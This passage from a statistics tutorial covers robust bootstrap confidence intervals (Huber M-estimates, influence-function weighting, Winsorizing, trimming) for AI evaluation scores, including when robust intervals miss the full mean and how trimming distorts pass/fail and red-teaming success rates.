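where σ is a robust measure of spread. In Huber's version, ψ(u) equals u when u lies between −c and c, and stays at −c or c beyond those limits. Scores near the centre therefore count as they would in an ordinary mean, while the pull of distant scores stops growing. The solution is also a weighted average of the scores, with weights

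ωᵢ = ψ((xᵢ − T)/σ) / (xᵢ − T).

The bootstrap then has four steps:

1. Compute T, σ and the weights from the original data.
2. Draw n scores with replacement, each with its original weight.
3. Compute their weighted average, T*.
4. Multiply the difference T* − T by a correction factor a, and use the corrected differences to form the interval.

The factor a is σΣωᵢ divided by Σψ′((xᵢ − T)/σ), where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. It corrects for keeping the weights fixed, which makes the resampled scores vary less than they would if the weights were recalculated in each resample.

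For the speed-ups, σ is 0.222, which is the MAD multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. With c = 1.345, the estimate limits the influence of any ratio more than 0.30 from the centre, which here means 0.65, 0.70, 1.35 and 21. T is 1.02, and the 21 gets 1.5% of the weight of an ordinary ratio. The correction factor is 1.17. Each additional copy of the 21 in a resample raises the corrected score by about 0.02, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary mean. The resulting 95% interval is 0.91 to 1.12. The full method also recomputes σ in each resample and adds a second correction, which is zero here because the estimate limits two ratios on each side.

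A larger tuning constant c gives more precision on clean data but less resistance to outliers. The value 1.345 makes Huber's estimate 95% as efficient as the mean when the data are normal. Other choices of ψ return to zero far from the centre, so extreme outliers get no weight. The method fails if outliers dominate the original fit, because every resample reuses the weights from that fit. With ten or more scores, the method can tolerate almost half being outliers, even in the far tails of the bootstrap distribution.

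Salibian-Barrera and Zamar applied the fast bootstrap to a robust regression of test scores from twenty schools on five explanatory variables. It found all six coefficients significant and took 2.2 seconds to compute. The ordinary bootstrap of the same regression took 820 seconds, gave intervals 2.5 to 4 times as long, and found only two coefficients significant. Speed matters less for a single benchmark average, which a computer can recalculate thousands of times in moments.

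### Drawing outliers less often

The influence-function bootstrap, which Amado and Pires introduced in 2004, keeps the ordinary mean and changes the drawing probabilities. Amado, Bianco and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Bootstrap*, describe how it works for a single average. For each score, compute its robust distance from the centre,

tᵢ = |xᵢ − median| / MAD,

with the MAD rescaled as above. The score's weight is

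wᵢ = 1 if tᵢ ≤ c, and wᵢ = exp(−(tᵢ − c)²/(2c²)) if tᵢ > c.

The probability of drawing score i is then wᵢ/Σwⱼ. Each resample contains n scores drawn with these probabilities, and its ordinary mean goes into the bootstrap distribution. Other weight functions are possible, but they must fall faster than 1/t². Otherwise an increasingly distant outlier could inflate the variance of the resampled means even as it is drawn less often.

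Amado and colleagues set c to 2.58, a distance that would include 99% of normal data. This gives full weight to every speed-up ratio between 0.45 and 1.60. The ratio of 21 has a distance of about 90 and a weight so close to zero that in practice it would never be drawn. The resampled means therefore come from the nineteen ordinary programs and give an interval of 0.91 to 1.09.

The weighting is severe even for less extreme ratios. If the twentieth program had sped up by a factor of 2.2, each draw would be 58% as likely to pick it as to pick an ordinary program. At a factor of 3.3, that relative likelihood would fall to about 1%. A threefold speed-up is unremarkable in software optimisation, but it would have almost no influence on this interval because the other nineteen ratios are so close together.

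The method fails when the MAD is zero, which happens whenever more than half the scores are identical. It therefore can't be used on most pass/fail results, or on some graded scores where many items tie at the minimum or maximum.

A related scheme keeps outliers but fixes their number in each resample. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) analyses household data with a method that down-weights roughly 1% of the households. To prevent too many outliers in a resample, its bootstrap resamples the down-weighted households and the others separately, then combines them. For the ordinary mean of the speed-ups, this scheme would include the speed-up of 21 exactly once in every resample and give an interval of 1.9 to 2.1. That is much too narrow for the full mean, because it treats the 5% frequency of such programs as known. The scheme needs an estimate that down-weights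 the outliers, as the paper's does.

### Intervals for the twenty speed-ups

The table compares the results for this hypothetical data set. All come from normal approximations or binomial probabilities instead of simulated resamples, so the second decimal place is approximate.

| Method | Score | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | Mean | 2.00 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | Mean | 2.00 | 0.9 to 4.0 |
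| Ordinary bootstrap | 10% trimmed mean | 1.02 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| Winsorized bootstrap | 10% trimmed mean | 1.02 | 0.92 to 1.12 |
| Standard-error formula | 10% trimmed mean | 1.02 | 0.91 to 1.13 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | Median | 1.03 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Trimming, then resampling | Median | 1.03 | 0.90 to 1.13 |
| Fast and robust bootstrap | Huber's M-estimate | 1.02 | 0.91 to 1.12 |
| Influence-function bootstrap | Weighted mean | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.09 |

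The resistant methods give closely matching intervals, none of which would change if the value of 21 were 41. This agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right, because all of them limit or ignore the same program. The intervals are for a core mean or something close to it, and none contains the sample's full mean of 2.0.

The influence-function interval is the shortest, partly because each resample draws twenty scores from effectively nineteen. The other intervals are slightly wider because trimmed means, medians and M-estimates are less precise than the mean when ordinary scores are spread as evenly as these.

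### Coverage in simulations

Amado and colleagues tested four kinds of interval on simulated data with a nominal coverage of 90%. They drew samples of 20 and 50 values from four populations:

- a standard normal distribution, with no outliers;
- a mixture in which a quarter of the values come from a normal distribution with nine times the variance;
- a standard normal distribution with 10% of the values replaced by 10;
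- the ratio of a normal variable to a uniform one, which has tails so heavy that its mean does not exist.

For each population and sample size, they generated 1,000 data sets and drew 2,000 resamples from each. The target was always 0, the centre of the uncontaminated data. Each cell of the table gives the coverage in percent, with the average interval length in brackets.

| Data | n | t-interval | Ordinary bootstrap | Influence-function bootstrap | Winsorized bootstrap |
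|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 89.9 (0.76) | 87.4 (0.71) | 87.1 (0.71) | 76.4 (0.56) |
| Normal | 50 | 90.1 (0.47) | 89.5 (0.46) | 89.2 (0.46) | 80.5 (0.38) |
| Mixture | 20 | 91.7 (1.28) | 87.3 (1.18) | 88.8 (1.08) | 76.6 (0.79) |
| Mixture | 50 | 90.3 (0.81) | 88.3 (0.78) | 90.0 (0.71) | 76.5 (–) |
| 10% at 10 | 20 | 82.0 (2.49) | 59.8 (2.29) | 86.4 (0.83) | 67.3 (0.72) |
| 10% at 10 | 50 | 4.8 (1.50) | 1.5 (1.46) | 89.0 (0.54) | 42.6 (0.49) |
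| Heavy tails | 20 | 95.1 (22.7) | 85.8 (20.1) | 88.0 (1.83) | 69.8 (1.89) |
| Heavy tails | 50 | 93.9 (26.5) | 82.9 (24.2) | 88.3 (1.18) | 67.8 (1.15) |

The missing length is one for which the paper repeats the ordinary bootstrap's figures, probably by mistake.

With one-sided outliers, more data reduced the coverage of the ordinary intervals. Replacing 10% of the values with 10 moves the sample mean to about 1. The t-interval extended 1.24 on each side of the mean at n = 20 and usually still included 0, but at n = 50 it extended only 0.75 and almost always excluded it. With heavy tails, the t-interval had good coverage only because it was more than twenty units long. The influence-function bootstrap kept its coverage between 86% and 90% throughout.

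### Why the Winsorized intervals were too short

The Winsorized intervals covered the target only 76% to 81% of the time even when the data were clean. But Amado and colleagues resampled Winsorized data and computed the ordinary mean, so their simulation did not test Singh's procedure, which uses such resamples to bootstrap a trimmed mean or an M-estimate.

The difference explains most of the shortfall in coverage. Winsorizing 10% of normal data at each end reduces the standard deviation by 18%. An interval for the ordinary mean of the altered data is therefore about 18% too short, and its coverage falls from 90% to about 82%. The simulated intervals fit this explanation. At n = 50, they were 18% shorter than the ordinary bootstrap's and had 80.5% coverage. A 10% trimmed mean would have a standard error 25% larger than that of the Winsorized data's ordinary mean, because the standard error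 formula for a trimmed mean divides by 0.8. This would make the interval about 3% longer than the ordinary one, which is reasonable because a trimmed mean is less precise on normal data.

The outliers at 10 also bias the ordinary mean upwards, because winsorizing only reduces them to moderately high values. This bias does not shrink as the sample grows, which is why coverage fell from 67% at n = 20 to 43% at n = 50.

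Salibián-Barrera followed Singh's proposal more closely in simulations, applying the Winsorized bootstrap to a Huber M-estimate and Winsorizing at 1.5 times the estimate's own cut-off, as Singh recommended. Up to 30% of the values were outliers, all on one side. Salibián-Barrera found no important difference in performance between this method and the fast and robust bootstrap, except in computing time. The low coverage in the table is therefore a reason to avoid averaging Winsorized data with the ordinary formula, not to reject the Winsorized bootstrap.

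### A correction to the influence-function bootstrap

The influence-function bootstrap can also produce intervals that are too short. With a small c, it down-weights many ordinary values, and the redrawn data become less spread out than they should be. Amado and colleagues therefore needed a large c, which lets moderate outliers through. Their correction allows a smaller c by reducing the number of values in each resample to

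n_new = [Σ√wᵢ + Σuᵢ(√wᵢ)′]² / Σwᵢ,

where uᵢ is the standardised distance from the centre and (√wᵢ)′ is the slope of √w at that distance. The formula makes the variance of the resampled means match that of a robust estimate with ψ(u) = u√w(u). For the speed-ups with c = 2.58, nineteen weights are 1 and the other is effectively 0, so n_new is 19²/19 = 19, the number of programs that remain.

They tested the corrected version on a standard normal distribution with outliers near −7 making up 0% to 30% of the values, at a nominal level of 95%. With c = 1.5, coverage on clean data was 91.5% for 20 values and 94.3% for 50. The lowest coverage was 89.0%, for 20 values with 30% outliers. This rose to 93.8% when they excluded samples in which most values were outliers, which no method of this kind can handle.

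Amado and colleagues compared these results with Salibián-Barrera's simulations of the same populations. Those simulations used a studentized form of the fast and robust bootstrap, which divides each recomputed score by its own standard error. It had better coverage than the corrected influence-function bootstrap at n = 20 but not in larger samples. When there were outliers, its intervals were the longest. The influence-function bootstrap with c = 1.5 gave the shortest intervals, followed by the Winsorized bootstrap. Amado and colleagues call the Winsorized bootstrap "weighted", but in Salibián-Barrera's thesis it is Singh's method.

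Getting an interval with roughly correct coverage is also easier than estimating the standard error. In the thesis, with 50 values and 30% outliers, the mean squared relative error of the estimated standard error was 12 for the fast and robust bootstrap, 41 for the Winsorized bootstrap and 95 for the ordinary one. An error of 12 means the estimate was off by about three and a half times the true value, so none of the methods estimated the standard error reliably with that many outliers.

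### Moderate outliers and skewed scores

These methods easily detect outliers at 10 or −7 in data with a standard deviation of 1, but less extreme outliers can do more harm. Amado and colleagues also tested the influence-function bootstrap on logistic regression, which models the probability of a pass or fail. When they added five misclassified points to samples of 100, coverage of the nominal 90% interval for one slope fell to 51%. Coverage rose to 82% when they moved those points further from the rest.

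Outliers on one side also leave a bias that no resampling scheme can detect. Adrover and colleagues calculate how large it can be. If 10% of the data are outliers, Huber's estimate can be wrong by up to 0.20 standard deviations, whatever the sample size. The standard error is about 0.10 standard deviations with 100 values and 0.03 with 1,000, so on a large benchmark the bias can be several times the interval's half-width. For the speed-ups, with 5% outliers, the limit is 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.02, which is almost exactly the difference between Huber's estimate of 1.02 and the ordinary programs' mean of 1.00. Adrover and colleagues recommend widening the interval by the largest possible bias, which requires an assumption about the share of outliers.

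The correction to the influence-function bootstrap assumes a roughly symmetric distribution, and Amado and colleagues found that it worked better on symmetric data. Costs, running times and speed-ups usually have a long upper tail, so the published figures may overstate coverage for them.

Generous trimming may be enough without a special resampling scheme. *Robust high-dimensional Gaussian and bootstrap approximations for trimmed sample means* (Resende, 2024) proves that the ordinary bootstrap of a trimmed mean works under heavy tails and contamination, even for thousands of means at once, as long as the share of contaminated values shrinks as the sample grows. In one simulated setting, with 200 observations of 1,000 variables, two observations were contaminated and the trimmed mean dropped nine values from each end. Resamples rarely contain more than nine copies of two outliers, so trimming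 usually removes them all. Across all the settings, the trimmed mean gave the shortest intervals while keeping high coverage, and a Winsorized mean gave somewhat longer intervals with higher coverage. The proof does not cover a benchmark where the share of outlier items stays fixed, for example at 5%, as the number of items grows.

### Extending the schemes to clustered results

All these simulations used independent observations, but evaluation results come in clusters. The natural extension is to apply each scheme to the averages of the units that the bootstrap redraws, such as item averages when it redraws items or family averages when it redraws families.

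- For the Winsorized bootstrap, compute an average for each item or family, Winsorize those averages and redraw them whole.
- For trimming before resampling, drop whole families and reduce the number drawn. With ten families and one dropped from each end, Singh's formula gives 10 × 0.8² = 6.4, so each resample would contain about six families.
- For the fast and robust bootstrap, fit the M-estimate to the family averages, give each family one weight and compute the correction factor from the families.
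- For the influence-function bootstrap, compute the distance tᵢ from the family averages and draw whole families with the resulting probabilities. A hierarchical bootstrap would use these probabilities only for families, then draw items and runs within them with equal chances.

If families differ in size and the score is an average over items, each resample also has to divide its total score by its total number of items instead of averaging the family averages.

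Weighting single runs would be simpler, but it limits outlying runs rather than outlying programs. Suppose an agent optimises a program three times, with speed-ups of 1, 1 and 61, an average of 21. Weighting runs almost removes the 61 and leaves the program with a score of about 1, while weighting programs almost removes the whole program, including its two ordinary runs. Weighting runs makes sense if the 61 is a timing error. But resampling the pooled runs from all the programs as if they were independent would make the interval too narrow, by a factor of up to √3 for three runs per program.

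Weighting whole families can exclude many ordinary ratios because of one outlier. Suppose there are several families of twenty programs each, with ordinary ratios spread as in the running example, and one family contains a ratio of 21. That family's average is about 2.0, while the others are within about 0.05 of 1.0. Its average is more than twenty robust standard deviations from the centre, so the influence-function bootstrap would almost never draw that family, including its nineteen ordinary ratios. With only ten or so families, the median and MAD used to compute the weights are also imprecise.

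No published study appears to have tested any of these extensions on clustered evaluation data. The closest tested method is for time series. In *Predictability Hidden by Anomalous Observations*, Camponovo, Scaillet and Trojani (2016) study whether financial variables predict stock returns. They use a bootstrap that redraws blocks of consecutive observations, and develop a version of fast resampling with data-driven weights. In simulations with 180 observations, about 4% of them outliers, conventional tests lost much of their ability to detect real predictability, while the weighted version largely kept it. However, the weights apply to single observations within the blocks, and a block of consecutive months is a different kind of cluster from the tasks in one software project.

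*Robust bootstrap procedures for the chain-ladder method* adapts the Winsorized and fast bootstraps to a triangle of insurance claims arranged by year. Because the calculation needs every cell of the triangle, the paper resamples residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. An evaluator could similarly fit item difficulties and resample the residuals, but the interval would then depend on the difficulty model.

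Evaluators can test an extension before relying on it, much as Agarwal and colleagues tested coverage on training runs. On a benchmark with many task families, an evaluator could repeatedly draw ten families, compute the interval from them, and count how often it contains the same kind of average taken over all the families.

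## What a robust interval covers when the outliers are real

The resistant intervals for the twenty speed-ups exclude the sample's full mean of 2.0. If the speed-up of 21 is real and the evaluator wants to estimate the full mean, these intervals are centred on the wrong value. More data make the problem worse because the intervals narrow around that value.

### Bias against width

Suppose a share 1 − ε of the items are ordinary, with mean μ₁, and a share ε are unusual, with mean μ₂. Then

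full mean = (1 − ε)μ₁ + εμ₂ = μ₁ + ε(μ₂ − μ₁).

A robust estimate stays close to μ₁, so it misses the full mean by about ε(μ₂ − μ₁). This bias depends on how common and how extreme the unusual items are, and not on the sample size n. The half-width of a 95% interval, however, is about 1.96σ₁/√n, where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the ordinary items, and it shrinks as n grows. A typical robust interval stops short of the full mean once n exceeds

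(1.96σ₁ / (ε|μ₂ − μ₁|))².

Suppose an agent places orders for a company. Each run's score is the overspend, the dollars the agent pays above a reference price, so a negative score is a saving. On 98% of runs the overspend averages $1 with a standard deviation of $1. On the other 2% the agent buys the wrong product and overspends by $30. The full mean is $1.58 and the bias is 0.02 × 29 = $0.58. The half-width is smaller than the bias once the number of runs exceeds (1.96/0.58)² = 11.4, so from 12 runs onwards.

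The table compares the robust interval with the ordinary t-interval for the same agent, assuming that ordinary runs are normally distributed and that the robust estimate centres exactly on μ₁.

| Runs | Half-width of robust interval | Robust interval contains $1.58 | t-interval contains $1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.57 | 48% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 2% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.20 | under 0.1% | 87% |
| 400 | 0.10 | under 0.1% | 93% |

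In practice a trimmed mean or Huber's estimate would settle a few cents above $1, which raises the threshold by only a few runs. The t-interval also has poor coverage in small samples, because 36% of samples of 50 contain no $30 run. But its coverage rises towards 95% as the number of runs grows, while the robust interval's coverage falls to zero.

The robust estimate remains useful at larger sample sizes than its interval does. If the two groups have the same spread, the robust estimate's mean squared error around the full mean is σ₁²/n + ε²(μ₂ − μ₁)², and the ordinary mean's is (σ₁² + ε(1 − ε)(μ₂ − μ₁)²)/n. The robust estimate has the smaller error as long as n is below (1 − ε)/ε, which is 49 runs here, so ignoring the unusual runs improves the estimate while a sample is expected to contain fewer than one of them. With between 12 and 49 runs, the robust estimate is more accurate than the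 ordinary mean, but its interval makes it look much more accurate than it is.

Widening the interval can restore its coverage. Adrover and colleagues add the largest possible bias to a robust interval, and show that it can be extended on just one side when the direction of the bias is known. The same idea works for the full mean. If a spending limit caps the overspend at $30 and the company is confident that at most 5% of runs are unusual, the full mean is at most 0.05 × 29 = $1.45 above the core mean. With 100 runs, the interval of $0.80 to $1.20 becomes $0.80 to $2.65. This wider interval contains the full mean, but it will never be shorter than $1.45, however many runs the company pays for.

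### A published simulation, counted against the other target

Amado and colleagues measured coverage in their simulations against 0, the centre of the uncontaminated values. In one setting, they replaced 10% of the values with 10, so the full mean was 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. They did not report coverage against 1, but it can be approximated from the interval lengths they reported. The table shows the results for 50 values and a nominal coverage of 90%. Its last column gives this approximation, which is not a published result.

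| Method | Average length | Coverage of 0 (published) | Coverage of 1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 1.50 | 4.8% | about 100% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 1.46 | 1.5% | about 100% |
| Influence-function bootstrap | 0.54 | 89.0% | about 0% |
| Winsorized bootstrap | 0.49 | 42.6% | about 0% |

The influence-function intervals centre close to 0 and typically end near 0.3, so they almost never cover the target of 1, despite their almost perfect coverage of the other target. The ordinary bootstrap intervals looked useless for that other target, but they are safe for this one because they centre near 1 and typically run from 0.3 to 1.7.

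The 100% figure overstates the ordinary bootstrap's coverage. The t-intervals have nearly the same length in every sample, which implies that every sample contained exactly five outliers. With that number fixed, the sample means vary with a standard deviation of only about 0.13. If the number of outliers varied as it would in a random draw of items, the ordinary bootstrap interval would cover 1 about 88% of the time, close to its nominal 90%.

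A robust interval can also miss both the core mean and the full mean. Adrover and colleagues report a simulation with standard normal data and outliers at 4, using 95% intervals around Huber's estimate. With 10% outliers, coverage of the core mean fell from 91% at 20 values to 39% at 200. The core mean is 0 and the full mean is 0.4. Huber's estimate limits the influence of outliers but does not remove it, so it settles between the two, near 0.2. At 200 values the average interval length was 0.35, so a typical interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.38 and contains neither mean. More distant outliers would not shift the estimate further, but they would move the full mean further from it.

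### The case for the core mean

Adrover and colleagues assume that a share 1 − ε of the data are good measurements and the rest come from an arbitrary source. If the $30 runs are logging errors, the ordinary mean of $1.58 describes the agent and a faulty logger together, and it would change if the logger were repaired or failed in a different way. Only the core mean then describes the agent. Robust statisticians make the same argument about bias and width, but with the core mean as the target. They object that the ordinary mean has a bias of ε(μ₂ − μ₁) relative to the core mean, and that in large data sets this bias matters more than sampling error.

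There is also a case for the core mean when the outliers are real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests agents on modified Atari games, prefers the interquartile mean because outliers can inflate the mean and overstate typical performance. This argument is strongest when the scale is arbitrary. An algorithm that scores 50 on James Bond, where an average human scores 1, is not fifty times as useful as a human player. Agarwal and colleagues found that on Procgen, a set of sixteen games, dividing scores by a standard algorithm's scores produced a heavy tail, so a few games dominated the mean. They recommended rescaling by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. If the choice of units can create or remove the tail, the full mean is not the expected value of anything a user would receive.

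A capped score can limit arbitrary high values without discarding items. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the optimality gap, the average shortfall below a desired score γ:

optimality gap = (1/n) Σ max(γ − xᵢ, 0).

With γ = 1, a score of 50 counts the same as a score of 1, while every failure counts in full. The gap equals γ minus the mean of the capped scores, so it still reflects a mean over all the items. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports the gap alongside the interquartile mean, with γ set to expert performance. The cap is appropriate if scores above γ have no extra value, which is a judgement about how the system will be used.

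### The case for the full mean

The company that uses the purchasing agent pays for every order, so over 1,000 orders it should expect to overspend by $1,580, of which about $600 comes from twenty runs. A budget based on the core mean would allow for only $1,000 of overspending. If the score measured damage instead of dollars, the total damage would also depend on the full mean, and the rare runs would be the main reason to hold the agent back.

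Survey statisticians face this problem routinely, because a national total includes its largest companies. *Outlier Robust Imputation of Survey Data via Reverse Calibration* (Ren and Chambers, 2002) uses a distinction that Chambers drew in 1986. A representative outlier is a correct value, and there is no reason to think it is unique in the population. A non-representative outlier is an error, such as a miscoded answer, and gives no information about the other units. Statisticians correct the errors during editing and keep the representative outliers in the estimate. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to check unusual runs before choosing an interval, which a later section discusses.

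Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont explain that classical robust methods are usually meant to describe the population of ordinary values, while a survey is meant to describe the whole population. Estimators with a high breakdown point are therefore generally unsuitable for surveys, because they can have a large bias. The methods they prefer are more stable than the ordinary estimate when a sample contains influential values, but converge to it as the sample and the population grow. A trimmed mean with a fixed trimming share does not meet this requirement, because its bias never goes away.

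One form of Winsorizing that Ren and Chambers describe comes closer to the requirement. If each sampled unit represents d units of the population, a value y above a cut-off K becomes

(y + (d − 1)K) / d.

The value counts in full for the unit that produced it, and as K for the d − 1 unobserved units it represents. Suppose the twenty programs are a random sample from a company's 200, so that each represents d = 10 programs, and K = 5. The speed-up of 21 becomes (21 + 9 × 5)/10 = 6.6, and the estimated mean is 1.28. If the company has only these twenty programs, d = 1, the speed-up stays at 21 and the mean is 2.0. Favre Martinoz and colleagues warn that a poor choice of K can make the error larger than that of the ordinary estimate.

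In reinforcement learning, the same dispute concerns failed training runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes DQN agents that flew off the screen in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and collected enormous penalties until a time limit ended the episode. The paper argues that discarding such agents ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. It also warns that a shorter time limit reduces the penalty a failing agent can collect, which makes the average look better and its variance smaller. Such a limit acts much like Winsorizing, but it reduces the penalties before they are recorded, so later analysis cannot recover the full mean.

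### Skewed scores without any contamination

Trimming can shift the average even if all items are of one kind, instead of the two kinds in the two-group model. When scores have a long upper tail, trimming an equal share from each end lowers the average, because the values dropped from the top lie much further out than those dropped from the bottom. If scores are symmetric, the trimmed mean and full mean have the same population value.

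The table uses scores whose logarithms follow a standard normal distribution. The scores all come from this one smooth distribution, with no errors and no separate group of outliers. Their median is 1.00 and their full mean is 1.65. For several robust estimates, the table shows the value the estimate converges to and the smallest sample at which the half-width of a 95% interval is less than the gap between that value and the full mean. The sample sizes are calculated from each estimate's large-sample standard error.

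| Estimate | Population value | Gap to full mean | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% trimmed from each end | 1.35 | 0.30 | 96 |
| 10% trimmed from each end | 1.24 | 0.41 | 41 |
| Interquartile mean | 1.07 | 0.58 | 17 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.65 | 15 |

The gap for the interquartile mean is as large as in the purchasing example, although these data contain no outlier group. It also depends on the trimming share, so an evaluator who reports a trimmed mean of such scores has to state the share. Real scores can be far more skewed. In *TraceLab*'s coding-agent sessions, the mean cost was almost sixteen times the median, so even a very precise interval for the median would be useless for predicting the bill.

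### When trimming reverses a comparison

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better might hope that the biases cancel. They cancel only if the models have similar tails. Suppose two purchasing agents handle the same ten orders, with these overspends in dollars:

- Agent A: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 21.
- Agent B: 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

A overspends by $3.00 on average and B by $2.00, so B is better by the mean. After dropping the lowest and highest value for each agent, the means are $1.13 for A and $2.00 for B, so A is better. Both rankings are correct for their own targets, because A is cheaper on almost every order but B is cheaper overall.

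More data can strengthen a wrong conclusion from a robust comparison. The agent from the first example has a full mean overspend of $1.58. A steadier agent might overspend by $1.30 on average, with a standard deviation of $1, and never make the $30 mistake. With 200 runs each, a robust comparison shows the first agent overspending by about $0.30 less, with a standard error of about $0.10, which looks conclusive. The full means show the steadier agent overspending by $0.28 less, but the standard error of that difference is $0.30, so the ordinary comparison is inconclusive. It would take about 900 runs per agent for a gap of that size to equal 1.96 standard errors.

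If one model has a higher share of scores than another above every threshold, trimming cannot reverse their order, because the first model's mean, median and trimmed means are all at least as high. Agarwal and colleagues note that one model rarely leads at every threshold on benchmarks with many tasks. In their Atari comparison, the algorithm IQN had more scores than Rainbow above twice the human level, but fewer above lower thresholds. Whether IQN ranks above Rainbow therefore depends on how much weight the summary gives to high scores.

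Published results contain such reversals. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods for exploring simulated environments. One variant, which adds its two signals for choosing where to go instead of multiplying them, ranked second by the interquartile mean of how much it explored and fifth by the median. It collapsed on some runs of the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean trimmed those runs. Averaging the published scores for the thirteen environments puts it third, behind a variant that it beats on the interquartile mean. Yang and colleagues regard this as a reason to use the interquartile mean, because it reports typical performance. But someone who can do only one training run in a hard maze has good reason to care about the collapses.

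Replacing the mean with the interquartile mean does not always change how methods rank. *PEARL* (2026) compares seven methods for learning from changing preferences, and every ranking was the same under both measures. The scores varied little between runs, so there were almost no extreme scores to remove.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) give an example in which neither the mean nor the median is satisfactory. They asked two versions of Llama-3.1 70B, the base model and one trained further to follow instructions, to forecast 100 simulated epidemics that grow exponentially and then decline after an intervention. The table gives the instruction-trained version's forecasting error divided by the base model's.

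| Forecast horizon | Ratio of means | Ratio of 10% trimmed means | Ratio of medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 210 steps | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 360 | 1.19 |

At 16 steps the instruction-trained version is worse by the mean, equal by the trimmed mean and better by the median, although Merrill and colleagues do not claim an effect at that horizon. At 210 steps its error was more than ten times the base model's on 41% of the epidemics, which barely affects the median. The failures do affect the mean, but a handful of absurd extrapolations determine its size. Merrill and colleagues therefore made the 10% trimmed mean their main summary. It excludes the most absurd forecasts and still shows the failure, because 10% trimming cannot remove a tail that includes 41% of the cases, though it would have hidden a failure on 2% of them.

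## Pass/fail results and red-teaming success rates

No single result can move a success rate far on a 0/1 scale, so there is less reason to trim pass/fail scores than speed-ups or costs. Trimming them can also do more damage, because most attempts on a well-defended model fail and robust methods drop the few successes as extreme values.

### Robust schemes on zeros and ones

Suppose a share p of the scores are 1 and the rest are 0. In sorted order the 0s come first, so trimming a share α from each end removes 0s from the bottom and 1s from the top. The trimmed mean is then

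trimmed success rate = (p − α) / (1 − 2α), for α < p < 1 − α.

If p is at most α, the result is 0, and if p is at least 1 − α, it is 1.

| Success rate | 5% trimmed from each end | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 100% |

The trimmed rate depends only on the ordinary rate p, so it adds no information. Trimming cannot reverse the order of two models' rates, although it can reverse their order on overspends. It does widen the gaps between mid-range rates and turn small differences near 0% or 100% into ties.

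In a hypothetical red-teaming exercise, 100 prompts are each tried once and three succeed. Trimming 5% of the results from each end removes all three successes, so the estimate is 0. A bootstrap resample has a trimmed rate above 0 only if it contains at least six successes, which happens 8% of the time. The 97.5th percentile of the number of successes is seven. Trimming removes five of those seven and leaves 90 results, for a rate of 2/90, or 2.2%. The percentile interval therefore runs from 0 to 2.2% and excludes the observed success rate of 3%.

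Winsorizing 5% of the scores at each end does worse, because it changes all three successes to 0. Every resample then consists of 0s, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The standard-error formula for a trimmed mean gives the same result, because it uses the standard deviation of the Winsorized scores.

The influence-function bootstrap can't be used here, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is 0. Huber's M-estimate fails for the same reason if it uses this measure of spread. Software that avoids dividing by 0 by giving the successes a weight of 0 would also return an interval from 0 to 0.

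### Intervals designed for proportions

Some intervals for a success rate are better than the bootstrap and require no resampling. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, is calculated from the binomial distribution. For s successes in n independent attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which s or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which s or fewer would have that probability. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, and often higher.

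The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96 and observed rate p, its ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) × √(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n).

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the unknown rate. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the distribution after s successes in n trials is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% credible interval. The table compares the methods for three successes in 100 trials.

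| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.3% to 6.3% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 7% |
| Percentile bootstrap, 5% trimmed | 0% to 2.2% |
| Winsorized bootstrap | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.1% to 8.4% |

The last three intervals are nearly the same, and they extend further above 3% than below it. The ordinary percentile interval includes 0, but the true rate can't be 0 when there are three genuine successes.

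Bowyer and colleagues compared such intervals in the simulations described earlier. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all. The bootstrap used 10,000 resamples. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than intended, and at any given level of coverage they were wider than the Wilson and Bayesian intervals.

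These results average over all rates from 0 to 100%, so they reveal little about rates near zero. Coverage at those rates can be calculated from the binomial distribution. With 50 independent attempts and a true rate of 4%, normal and percentile bootstrap intervals both cover the true rate about 87% of the time. Almost all the misses come from the 13% of samples with no successes. Wilson and Bayesian intervals have 95% coverage, and Clopper-Pearson intervals have 99%.

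Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single success rate, and Bayesian intervals for comparing two models. If one model has three successes in 100 and another has none, a uniform prior gives a 94% probability that the first model's true rate is higher. With 5% trimming, both models score 0. The prior matters most in small samples. When Bowyer and colleagues generated true rates that clustered around 17% but kept the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples but improved quickly as the samples grew.

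### Zero successes

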